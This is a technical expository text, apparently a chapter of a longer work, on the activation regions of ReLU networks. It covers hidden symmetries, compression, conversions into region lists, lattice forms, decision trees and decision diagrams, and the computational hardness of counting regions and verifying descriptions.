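A weight with no effect is an example of what researchers call a hidden symmetry: a way of changing the parameters, other than reordering and rescaling, that leaves the function the same. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which hidden symmetries arise:

- A unit is never active, so small changes to its parameters have no effect.
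- Two connected units in consecutive layers are never active together.
- A later unit is off wherever some detail from earlier layers would show.
- The outputs of a layer all lie in a flat subset of the space available to them, so that different weights in the next layer give the same result.

A description of a network's function can leave out thresholds that bound its activation regions. For example, the two-layer function max(0, max(0, x) − 1) equals max(0, x − 1), so the first unit's threshold at x = 0 does not appear in the output. Moving that threshold to −½ and adjusting the second bias gives max(0, max(0, x + ½) − 1½), which is the same function with different activation regions. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that whole layers can hide a threshold in this way.

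Some weight settings do not have these redundancies. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries, at least when the comparison excludes exceptional settings. Grigsby and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two, without excluding exceptional settings.

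It follows that the maximum functional dimension of such an architecture is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Functional dimension is the number of independent ways small changes to the parameters can alter the function. For the example network, the maximum is 25,418, as in the count above, but some weight settings give a lower value. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) showed that the amount of redundancy varies across the parameter space.

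The word "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not to weight settings. It is still largely an open question how much of the parameter space is free of hidden symmetries, but Grigsby and colleagues estimated this for small networks by generating 5,000 random networks of each shape and computing how many had the maximum functional dimension. Each network had as many inputs as units in each hidden layer.

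| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The true shares could be somewhat higher, because the method tests a finite sample of inputs and can miss ways the function changes. Hidden redundancy is evidently common in deep, narrow networks, but a single instance makes few weights superfluous. In the largest of these networks, which has 1,215 parameters, a unit that is never active makes 30 weights superfluous, while two units that are never active together make only one superfluous.

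For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an exact test. Apart from exceptional settings, a hidden symmetry exists only if the signs of the second layer's weights and biases form one of three patterns:

- All of one unit's incoming weights and its bias are negative, so it is never active.
- All of one unit's incoming weights and its bias are positive, so it is always active and acts as a linear unit.
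- Every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while all its other weights and its bias are negative. The second layer then hides that unit's threshold.

If both hidden layers have five units, between 84 and 92 per cent of the parameter space is free of hidden symmetries. With 32 units in each, less than one part in 100 million of the space has them, because so many random signs almost never all agree. The analysis also gives an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function.

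Checking each pair of consecutive layers does not rule out hidden symmetries in a deeper network. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers that has a hidden symmetry even though no consecutive pair of layers does. Checking for removable units is not enough either. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which removing any unit changes the function, but two always-active units in the last hidden layer can exchange parts of their weights without changing it. This makes two parameters redundant in addition to the usual scaling factors, so the smallest network for a function is not always its shortest description.

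### A table of patterns for a given set of inputs

A user may care about only a fixed set of m inputs, such as a training set. The activation patterns of N units on these inputs form a table of N × m zeros and ones. For the example network and the 60,000 MNIST training images, the table has 32 × 60,000 = 1,920,000 bits, more than twice as many as the parameters take up. But most tables of this size can't be produced by any choice of parameters, so a reader who has the images needs far fewer bits to identify the right one.

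The hyperplane count from the previous section shows why, with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. A hidden unit has 785 parameters, so each possible unit is a point in a 785-dimensional space. Each image cuts this space with a hyperplane through the origin, which separates the units that are active on the image from those that are not. Then 60,000 such hyperplanes make at most

2 × [C(59,999, 0) + C(59,999, 1) + … + C(59,999, 784)]

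pieces, or about 2^6,025. One column of the table thus takes about 6,025 bits instead of 60,000, and all 32 columns take about 193,000 bits, a tenth of the full table. With twice as many images, the full table would double in size, but the compressed one would grow only to about 218,000 bits.

In deeper networks, a unit's preactivation on a given input is no longer linear in the parameters, but once the patterns of the earlier layers are fixed, it is a polynomial in them, of degree l for a unit in layer l. Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that m polynomials of degree at most k in W variables, with m at least W, have at most (4ekm/W)^W combinations of positive and negative signs, where e is about 2.718. Applying such a bound layer by layer shows that, for a network with W parameters and L layers, the table for m inputs takes on the order of WL log m bits when m is large.

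Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian used this method in 2019 to bound the VC dimension of piecewise-linear networks. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way by varying its weights. Labelling m inputs in all 2^m ways requires at least 2^m different sign combinations. Since the number of combinations grows much more slowly than 2^m, m can be at most on the order of WL log W.

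The compressed table is shorter than the parameters because it specifies only which units are active on the 60,000 images. It doesn't determine the network's outputs on those images or which units will be active on a new image.

### Are trained weights typical?

The counting bound holds for most weight settings when all values are equally likely. Training does not pick weights this way, so a trained network might have a much shorter description than the bound suggests.

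Some of the saving comes from the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number uses eight bits for its exponent, which gives its rough size. If the weights follow a bell curve, these eight bits contain only about 2.5 bits of information, because most weights are of similar size. A code that uses fewer bits for common exponents can store the same weights exactly in about 26.5 bits each.

A description of how the network was trained can be much shorter. If the reader already has the training images, then the training code, its settings and its random seed are enough to reproduce the weights exactly, provided the arithmetic is deterministic. A script of 4,000 characters takes 32,000 bits, about a twenty-fifth of the size of the stored parameters, if its numerical library counts as part of the language. But running the script only gives the reader the same 25,450 numbers, which are no easier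 to understand than before, so a very short description can be useless for interpretation.

The trained networks examined so far seem to contain little exact redundancy of the simplest kind. In *Linearity-based neural network compression*, Dobler and Lemmerich (2025) looked for units that are always active. Such a unit never uses the flat part of its ReLU, so a direct linear connection between the neighbouring layers can replace it without changing any output. From the second hidden layer on, a unit is guaranteed to be always active if its weights and bias are nonnegative. In 61 networks trained on different classification tasks, they found 18 units with only positive weights and biases, all in the first layer, where negative inputs can still switch them off. No unit was provably always active, as one would expect if the signs were random, since units in the later layers of these networks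 have at least 64 incoming weights.

Approximate redundancy was much more common. Dobler and Lemmerich next removed units that were active on most of the data they tried, even if other inputs could switch them off. On two further tasks, this made the networks about 10 per cent smaller with no change in performance, and up to a third smaller with a small increase in error. Most of the 61 networks shrank to a quarter of their size without losing accuracy, but some lost up to 50 percentage points of accuracy.

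They also combined this method with pruning, which removes the least active units. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, pruning reduced a network from 2.84 million parameters to 1.60 million, with an accuracy of 73.6 per cent. Replacing nearly linear units then reduced it to 1.45 million with no further loss of accuracy, and to about 0.6 million with a slight loss. Simple linear classifiers are more accurate than this on Fashion-MNIST, so part of the saving may be due to the network using its parameters inefficiently.

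Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At eight bits per parameter, the example network would take 203,600 bits. In 2015 Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally combined pruning, quantisation and a compact code to shrink AlexNet, an image classifier, by a factor of 35 with no loss of accuracy.

These results do not show that the original region maps have short descriptions, because the smaller network is an exact description of a different function that performs about as well on the test data. Dobler and Lemmerich call their compression lossless when test performance stays the same, but the outputs on individual inputs may still change. Rounding a weight moves a boundary, and removing a unit that is nearly always active merges regions that were separate in the original network.

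Nobody knows how short an exact description of a particular trained network could be, and there may be no way to find out. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a fixed set of sound axioms can't prove that any specific object's complexity is above a certain constant, which is roughly the length of a program that lists everything the axioms imply. Someone may find a much shorter exact description of a trained network, but if none exists, it may be impossible to prove that.

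## Writing the regions out as lists, formulas and decision trees

A network's weights describe all its regions exactly, but it is hard to look anything up in them. Other exact descriptions make questions about the regions easier to answer, but most are longer than the weights.

### Length against ease of queries

Computer scientists study this exchange as knowledge compilation, mostly for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. They spend a lot of time once converting a formula into a convenient form, so that they can then answer many queries quickly. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, compare more than a dozen forms by their succinctness and the queries they make easy. Form A is at least as succinct as form B if there is a polynomial p such that every description of size s in form B has an equivalent of size at most p(s) in form A. The definition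 doesn't require a fast way to find that equivalent.

A query counts as easy if a computer can answer it in time polynomial in the length of the description. Darwiche and Marquis consider eight queries. In the table, a function accepts an input if it returns 1. Each form is less succinct than the one above it, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

| Form | Easy queries |
| --- | --- |
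| Any circuit of and-gates and or-gates, with negation only at the inputs | None |
| The same, if the branches feeding an and-gate never share a variable | Three: whether the function accepts any input, whether a given clause follows from it, and what all the accepted inputs are |
| The same, if at most one branch feeding an or-gate can be true at a time | Six: also whether the function accepts every input, whether it accepts every input with certain values fixed, and how many inputs it accepts |
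| Ordered decision diagram with a fixed order of variables | All eight: also whether two descriptions agree and whether one implies the other |
| List of all accepted inputs | All eight |

The last two rows differ only in length. For a function that accepts a 100-bit input if at least one bit is 1, a list of accepted inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 entries, while a decision diagram that checks the bits in order needs 100 nodes. A complete list can therefore be far longer than necessary to answer the same queries.

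Some functions have no description that is both short and easy to query, however long the conversion takes. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that, unless another widely believed conjecture is false, no form gives every Boolean formula a polynomial-size description from which a computer can tell in polynomial time whether a given clause follows. The same limit applies to ReLU networks, because a small network can reproduce any list of clauses on 0/1 inputs. For the clause "A or B or not C", the unit max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 if the input violates the clause and 0 otherwise. The network needs only one such unit per clause, and it accepts an input if they all output 0. So for some networks, no short description makes it easy to check whether the network can still accept once certain inputs are fixed.

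A form that suits a computer may be unreadable to people. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write fairly easily from languages meant for computation, and they note that the most powerful computational languages are unsuitable for people to interpret directly.

### Lists of regions

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives an algorithm that turns a ReLU network into a list of regions. The algorithm handles networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose final layer clips each output to the same range.

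The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time. For each hidden unit, it considers two cases, a preactivation of at most zero and one of at least zero, and adds the corresponding inequality to the region's description. It then substitutes zero or the unit's affine function, respectively, into the next layer. The output unit has three cases, because its value may be below 0, above 1 or in between. For 50 hidden units and one output, this gives 3 × 2⁵⁰ candidate regions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, most of them empty.

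Two shortcuts make the search feasible for small networks. After each layer, the algorithm checks whether any input satisfies all the inequalities so far, and abandons the branch if none does. It does this check with linear programming, an efficient method for optimising under linear inequalities. When a unit has the same sign for all permitted inputs, the algorithm tries only that sign.

Preto and Finger ran the algorithm on 1,100 networks with random weights, with one to ten hidden layers and one to ten units per layer. The longest list had 1,852 regions and came from a network with five layers of ten units. Networks with the same 50 units arranged in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions. Preto and Finger conclude that the number of regions rises more sharply with width than with depth. But each network had as many inputs as units per layer, so the wider networks also had more inputs,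 which raises the count by itself.

The network with 1,852 regions has 561 weights and biases. Its list needs 20,372 numbers for the affine functions alone, plus more for the inequalities. Almost any question about the network is easy to answer from the list, relative to the list's length. A computer can check whether any input in a given box leads to an output above 0.9 by solving one linear program per region. It can check whether two networks compute the same function by comparing the formulas for each pair of overlapping regions. Finding the region of a single input is less convenient, because without an index the computer may have to try the entries one by one. Preto and Finger expect such lists to become unmanageable for networks of practical size.

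### Maxima of minima

A continuous piecewise-linear function can also be written as a maximum of minima of affine functions, called a lattice form. The two-input example from the first section, f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)), is already in this form.

Preto and Finger describe how to obtain it from a list of regions. For each region, take its own formula together with every other formula that is at least as large throughout the region, and form the minimum of this group. The function is the maximum of all the groups. In the example, we can divide the plane into four convex regions:

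- On x > 0, y > x, the formula is −x. The formula 0 is larger throughout and −y is smaller, so the group is min(0, −x).
- On x ≤ 0, y > 0, the formula is 0. The formula −x is at least as large throughout and −y is smaller, so the group is again min(0, −x).
- On x > 0, y ≤ x and on x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, the formula is −y. Neither of the others is at least as large throughout, so the group is just −y.

The maximum of these groups is max(−y, min(0, −x)).

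The recipe works if the list has what Preto and Finger call the lattice property. For any two regions i and j, some formula in the list must be no larger than region i's formula throughout region i, and no smaller than region j's formula throughout region j. Without this property, one of the groups may exceed the function somewhere, which makes the maximum wrong. Repeatedly splitting regions along the lines where two formulas are equal always produces the property eventually, but it makes the list longer.

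Only one of the 1,100 random networks needed this remedy. It had 25 hidden units and 91 regions, and the condition failed for 36 of its 8,190 ordered pairs of regions. The test included no trained networks. Comparing two formulas throughout a region takes one linear program. The number of programs grows only with the square of the list's length, but a list of 1,852 regions can still require about 3.4 million.

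A lattice form is easy to evaluate because the reader can insert the input and compare numbers without finding its region. Checking whether the output ever crosses a threshold is easy in one direction and hard in the other. The output exceeds the threshold at some input if and only if all the formulas in some group exceed it at that input, which a computer can check with one linear program per group. For the output to fall below the threshold at some input, every group must contain a formula that falls below it there. With 20 groups of three formulas, there are about 3.5 billion ways to choose one formula from each group, and no efficient method is known for the general case. Darwiche and Marquis likewise record that, for Boolean formulas made of alternatives, it is easy to tell whether any input satisfies the formula but hard to tell whether all inputs do.

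Preto and Finger also translate lattice forms into Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Negation subtracts the value from 1, and "or" adds two values and caps the sum at 1. Maxima and minima can be built from these operations, so a network becomes a set of logical formulas. A user can then add a safety requirement as another formula for a verification program to check. The translation takes polynomial time, not counting the time needed to list the regions.

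### Decision trees

A decision tree lets a reader find an input's region by answering a series of questions. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) argues that a neural network has an exactly equivalent tree, and extends the argument to convolutional networks, skip connections and normalisation. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is active. The test for a first-layer unit is the same on every branch, but the test for a later unit varies by branch. Each leaf holds the affine function for one activation pattern.

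For the two-input example, with six hidden units, the full tree has 64 leaves and 127 nodes in total. Only seven leaves are reachable. Without the tests whose answers are already settled, this tree remains:

- Is x > 0?
  - Yes: is y > 0?
    - Yes: is y > x?
      - Yes: the output is −x.
      - No: the output is −y.
    - No: is −y > 0?
      - Yes: the output is −y.
      - No: the output is 0.
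  - No: is y > 0?
    - Yes: the output is 0.
    - No: is −y > 0?
      - Yes: the output is −y.
      - No: the output is 0.

The input (1, 3) satisfies three tests and gives the output −1, as before. But a smaller tree computes the same function. Its first test is x > 0. If this is true, the next test is y > x, and the output is −x if true and −y if false. If x > 0 is false, the next test is y > 0, and the output is 0 if true and −y if false. This tree has three tests and four leaves. A unit-by-unit conversion doesn't produce this tree because the conversion reproduces all the activation regions, including those that make no difference to the output.

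The queries that are easy with a list are also easy with a tree, because the tests on the path to a leaf are the inequalities that define its region. A tree also finds the region of an input with at most one test per unit. But it needs at least one leaf for every activation region, so it is no shorter than a list. Jaakkola and Lee prove in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units can implicitly represent a tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share parameters, but this sharing is lost when the tree is written out in full.

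People find ordinary decision trees readable when they are small and each test uses a single feature, such as a patient's age. In a tree made from a network, each test compares a weighted sum of all the features with zero, so a single test on an MNIST image can involve 784 pixels.

### Trees built from the patterns in a data set

Most of the full tree is useless if the inputs of interest follow only a few of its paths. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, use this in an algorithm called RENTT, which builds only the paths that occur in a given data set:

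1. Run all the samples through the first layer and record which activation patterns occur.
2. For each of these patterns, multiply out the weights to express the next layer's preactivations as affine functions of the original input. These functions supply the tests for the next levels of the tree.
3. Extend each pattern only by the combinations that occur among its samples, and repeat for every hidden layer.
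4. Store the resulting affine function at each leaf. If the network ends with a smooth function such as softmax, apply it to the leaf's result.

Monke and colleagues trained networks on nine tasks, including two simple functions. All but one of the networks had eight units in the first layer and four in the second, and a full tree for a network of that size has 8,191 nodes. The table shows some of the trees that RENTT produced.

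| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute value of a number | 1 | 12 | 39 |
| Wine quality | 13 | 12 | 68 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 12 | 201 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The tree in the first row again follows the structure of the network's units rather than the function they compute. A tree for the absolute value needs only one test and two leaves.

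The last row shows how quickly RENTT's trees become too long to read. RENTT removes almost all of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁹ nodes that a full tree for 96 units would have, but the remaining tree still has about 1,300 nodes for each of the network's 5,831 weights and biases.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with an earlier exact algorithm by Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) on three of the smaller data sets. They fitted lines to the measured times and extrapolated to 10,000 hidden units. By this estimate, RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and the older algorithm about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. These estimates are for data sets of 150 to 1,728 samples, and a tree can have no more paths than there are samples. A larger data set can fill many more paths, as it did for the forest network, which has only 96 units.

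On the data used to build it, the tree gives the same outputs as the network up to rounding. Monke and colleagues report identical accuracy for both, but they used the training and test data together to decide which paths to keep, so this doesn't show how the tree handles new inputs. An input with a new activation pattern reaches a node with no branch for it. Software can add the missing branch, but only if it still has the original network. Removing only the impossible patterns would keep the tree exact everywhere, but would take much more time and memory.

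How much this matters depends on the data. The car data set contains every possible combination of its six features, so no valid input is missing. The forest tree has 7.6 million nodes and roughly a hundred levels, so it must have more than 70,000 leaves, and an average leaf holds at most about eight of the 581,012 samples. New inputs may therefore often have patterns that are not in the tree, though Monke and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

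Because of the missing branches, a user can also use a pruned tree to confirm that a dangerous output, such as one above 5, is possible, but not to rule one out. If a leaf contains an input with an output above 5, the network gives that output too, because each leaf is exact. If no leaf contains one, the network may still produce such an output in a region that contains no points from the data set.

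Monke and colleagues extend the theory to other kinds of network, which need larger trees. A max-pooling unit that picks the largest of four values needs six pairwise comparisons, and the tree for a recurrent network needs a level for every unit at every time step. Their program so far handles only fully connected networks. They concede that the trees are too complex to understand directly, and use them mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output.

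### Decision diagrams for binarised networks

A decision diagram avoids some of a tree's repetition by letting different branches lead to the same node. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compiles a restricted kind of network into such diagrams. The network's inputs are all 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 1 if its preactivation is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so every unit computes a Boolean function even though the weights can be any real numbers.

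One of their examples is a unit that outputs 1 if

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is 0, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is 1, both A and B must be 1. An ordered decision diagram tests the variables in a fixed order, here C, then A, then B. The result depends only on B when C and A are both 0 or both 1. Both cases can lead to the same node for B, so the diagram needs four test nodes where a tree needs five.

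This merging can make the diagram much smaller when the weights are whole numbers. After some of the inputs have been read, the rest of the calculation depends only on their weighted sum. With 100 inputs and weights from −10 to 10, the sum can take at most 1,001 values, so the diagram needs at most 1,001 nodes for each input, or about 100,000 in all. Without the restriction to whole numbers, Shi and colleagues can guarantee only a size on the order of 2^(n/2) for n inputs, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. In practice, one can scale the weights up and drop the remaining decimals. Shi and colleagues say this let them compile networks with hundreds of input features, while an earlier method managed only dozens.

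Connecting the diagrams compiled for individual units produces a circuit that may not make any query easy to answer. Shi and colleagues therefore convert the circuit into a sentential decision diagram. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains that such a diagram branches on several variables at once and groups some of their combinations together. It can be exponentially smaller than an ordered decision diagram. The conversion starts at the inputs and combines the diagrams gate by gate. Combining two diagrams takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a single step is easy, but a long series of steps can produce an enormous diagram.

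One query Shi and colleagues study is robustness, the number of input bits that must change before the network's decision changes. This is hard to compute for an arbitrary Boolean function, but with an ordered decision diagram it takes time proportional to the diagram's size. They also show how to calculate the exact average robustness over all possible inputs, whereas testing a sample of images can only estimate it. In their study of handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data were both highly accurate but differed greatly in robustness.

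### Between ReLU networks and other forms

Compilation works for networks of threshold units, so a ReLU classifier could be compiled by first converting it into a threshold network. Xingyuan Pan and Vivek Srikumar showed in 2016 that any ReLU network with one hidden layer and a yes-or-no output can be converted this way, but that the threshold network may need exponentially more hidden units.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a network with n inputs and n ReLU units accepts an input if

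max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + … + max(0, xₙ) ≤ 1

A network with n ReLU units can accept an input exactly when max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, xₙ) ≤ 1. This holds exactly when the sum of every nonempty selection of the inputs is at most 1. With two inputs, the conditions are x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs has three straight sides. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 1 selections, each giving the boundary a flat face. In a threshold network, each first-layer unit makes one flat cut, and the output can change only at these cuts. A threshold network therefore needs a first-layer unit for every face, which means 1,048,575 of them to match 20 ReLU units.

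Converting linear pieces into a ReLU network takes far fewer resources than the reverse. In 2022, Kuan-Lin Chen, Harinath Garudadri and Bhaskar Rao showed that a continuous function with q linear pieces needs at most on the order of q² hidden units, whatever the number of inputs. If the pieces use only k different formulas, the bound falls to the order of qk. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a network.

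A lattice form shows how ReLU units can do this. The larger of two numbers is

max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b)

which takes three units, and a minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. A network can find the largest of many numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the winners, as in a knockout tournament. If a function has a lattice form with q groups of at most k formulas, a network of this kind needs on the order of qk units.

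*Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* shows that a neural network can also simulate a binary decision diagram whose levels are all of similar size. For a diagram with n nodes, the network needs on the order of n nodes and one more layer than the diagram has levels.

By the definition of succinctness that Darwiche and Marquis use, ReLU networks are therefore at least as succinct as lists of regions. The reverse is false, since the sawtooth network from the second section has 2^L pieces and only 2L units. Converting a network to a list and back can also make it much larger. Preto and Finger obtained a list of 1,852 regions from a network with 50 hidden units, and a bound on the order of q² would allow the network rebuilt from that list to have millions. The bound is this large because it has to cover any arrangement of 1,852 pieces, whereas the pieces in that list all came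 from the same 561 parameters.

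## How hard it is to answer questions about the regions

A list of regions makes most questions easy to answer, but the list can be exponentially longer than the weights. Answering questions directly from the weights would be better, but for many natural questions there is strong evidence that no method does this quickly for every network.

### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They sort problems into classes:

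- P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. One such question is whether a network's output ever exceeds 5.
- coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. One is whether a network's output stays at or below 5 for all inputs.
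- #P contains the problems of counting how many certificates there are.

A problem is hard for a class if an efficient program can translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is SAT. A SAT formula is a set of clauses, each a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps.

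Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, in which case SAT has no efficient algorithm. Most also believe that NP and coNP differ, in which case some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of being unsatisfiable. Under the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed for SAT grows exponentially with n even when no clause has more than three entries. This hypothesis allows an algorithm that takes 1.3ⁿ steps but rules out one that takes 2^√n steps. Nobody has proved any of these conjectures.

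### Counting the regions of one hidden layer

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. Zaslavsky's formula from the second section gives the count immediately, but it is exact only when the hyperplanes are in general position. The hard cases are networks whose hyperplanes meet in special ways.

One can build such a network from any graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, using one input per point and one unit per line. Each unit's preactivation is the difference between the inputs at the two ends of its line, so the activation pattern shows which end of each line has the larger input. For a triangle, the preactivations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₁ − x₃. The three planes where these are zero cut three-dimensional space into six regions, whereas three planes in general position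 would make eight. Two regions are missing because x₁ ≤ x₃ is impossible if x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₃, and x₁ > x₃ is impossible if x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₃.

A graph defines a set of hyperplanes, with one hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ for each edge between vertices i and j. The number of regions these hyperplanes create equals the number of ways to direct every edge without forming a cycle. Counting those ways is #P-complete, and Nathan Linial used this correspondence to show that counting the regions created by arbitrary hyperplanes is #P-complete too. Random weights almost never produce hyperplanes that intersect in the special ways these can, so the theorem does not show that the regions of a typical one-layer network are hard to count.

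Checking whether a one-layer network has more than one region is much easier. The network has more than one activation region if any unit has a nonzero incoming weight. Under the definitions that depend only on the function, it has a single region if all the bends in its output cancel, as in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other, so a polynomial-time algorithm can group the units that share a hyperplane and check each group separately.

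### From a logical formula to a network

With two hidden layers, the same yes-or-no question becomes NP-complete for the four definitions that depend only on the function. Wang showed in 2022 that it is NP-hard for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues prove hardness for two hidden layers by translating any SAT formula into a network that has more than one region exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

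One of their examples is the formula

(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)

Only x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 satisfies it, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. As in the previous section, one ReLU unit per clause outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To get the unit's preactivation, start from 1, subtract x for every plain variable and subtract 1 − x for every negated one. The clause "not x₁" becomes max(0, x₁), and "x₁ or x₂" becomes max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At inputs made of zeros and ones, the sum of these units is the number of false clauses. A single unit in the second layer could then compute

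max(0, ε − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂))

for some small positive number ε. This equals ε at (0, 1) and 0 at the other three corners of the square.

This isn't enough, because the network also accepts inputs between and beyond the corners. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". But at the input (½, ½) all four clause units output 0, so the second-layer unit outputs ε. The network would have more than one region even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

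Stargalla and colleagues therefore add a function T that is zero at the corners and negative everywhere else. For each variable, T subtracts the distance from x to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer. Four ReLU units per variable can compute this:

−max(0, −x) − max(0, x) + max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 2x − 2)

The second-layer unit now outputs max(0, ε + T − the sum of the clause units), with ε = 1/(n + 1) for n variables. For the two-variable formula, ε is ⅓.

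| Input | Sum of clause units | T | Output without T | Output with T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | −3 | ⅓ | 0 |

The same construction works for every formula. If some coordinate is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, then T is at most −ε and the output is 0. Otherwise the input is less than ε away from some corner in every coordinate. If that corner makes a clause false, the clause's unit outputs 1 at the corner. Moving from the corner to the input lowers this by at most nε, so the unit still outputs at least 1 − nε = ε, and the network's output is again 0. If the corner satisfies every clause, the network outputs ε at the corner. So the network computes the zero function, which has one region, exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

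The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 4n + m units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, so the example has 11 hidden units. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm that decides whether such a network has more than one region needs time exponential in the number of inputs.

### Approximate counts

Approximating the number of regions is also hard. We can add the outputs of k copies of the network, each with its own inputs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the sum is zero everywhere and has one region. If it is satisfiable, each copy can be in a zero or nonzero region independently of the others, so the sum has at least 2ᵏ regions. An efficient algorithm that approximated the count well enough to distinguish these two cases would therefore solve SAT efficiently.

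With three hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues get a sharper result by adjusting the construction so that each satisfying assignment adds exactly 2ⁿ open connected regions to the single zero region. Deciding whether a network has one region or at least 2ⁿ + 1 is then NP-hard, and with 20 inputs 2ⁿ + 1 is more than a million. Because the network has exactly 2ⁿ regions for each satisfying assignment, plus the zero region, counting the regions is as hard as counting the assignments. They note that this holds even for networks with relatively few regions. For one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a good approximation of the count can be computed efficiently.

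Counting regions takes a lot of time but does not always take much memory. To count activation regions, an algorithm can check the patterns one at a time and keep a running total. Affine regions need a different method, because many patterns can share a formula and a list of the formulas already seen could be exponentially long. The algorithm instead goes through every formula whose coefficients are short enough to occur and checks whether any pattern produces it.

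| Problem | Activation and proper activation regions | Convex and open connected regions | Closed connected and affine regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than one region? (one hidden layer) | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| More than one region? (two hidden layers) | Efficient | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact count (one hidden layer) | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Approximate count (two or more hidden layers) | Not covered | NP-hard | NP-hard |
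| Exact count with polynomial memory (any depth) | Possible | Not known | Possible for affine, not known for closed connected |

For convex regions, it is unclear whether any algorithm is guaranteed to finish, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the input space into convex pieces.

### Checking that a description is correct

Some short descriptions of a network, such as lists of regions and lattice forms, can be turned into ReLU networks. Checking that such a description is exactly faithful means checking that two networks agree on every input. A single network can compute the difference between their outputs, so the question is whether this difference is zero everywhere. Stargalla and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can decide this for networks with one hidden layer. When the number of hidden layers is fixed at two or more, the problem is coNP-complete.

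If the formula in the SAT construction is unsatisfiable, "the output is always 0" is a complete and correct description of the network. No description could be much shorter, but proving it correct amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

It follows that, unless NP = coNP, some correct short descriptions have no short proof that they are correct. A proof counts as short if its length is polynomial in the combined length of the network and the description. Suppose every correct short description had a short proof in some proof system whose proofs a program can check efficiently. Each proof would certify that two networks agree, so network equivalence would be in NP. Every problem in coNP translates into network equivalence, so all of coNP would be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow made this argument for logical formulas in 1979. Wrong descriptions,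 by contrast, always have short refutations, because it is enough to identify one region on which the description disagrees with the network.

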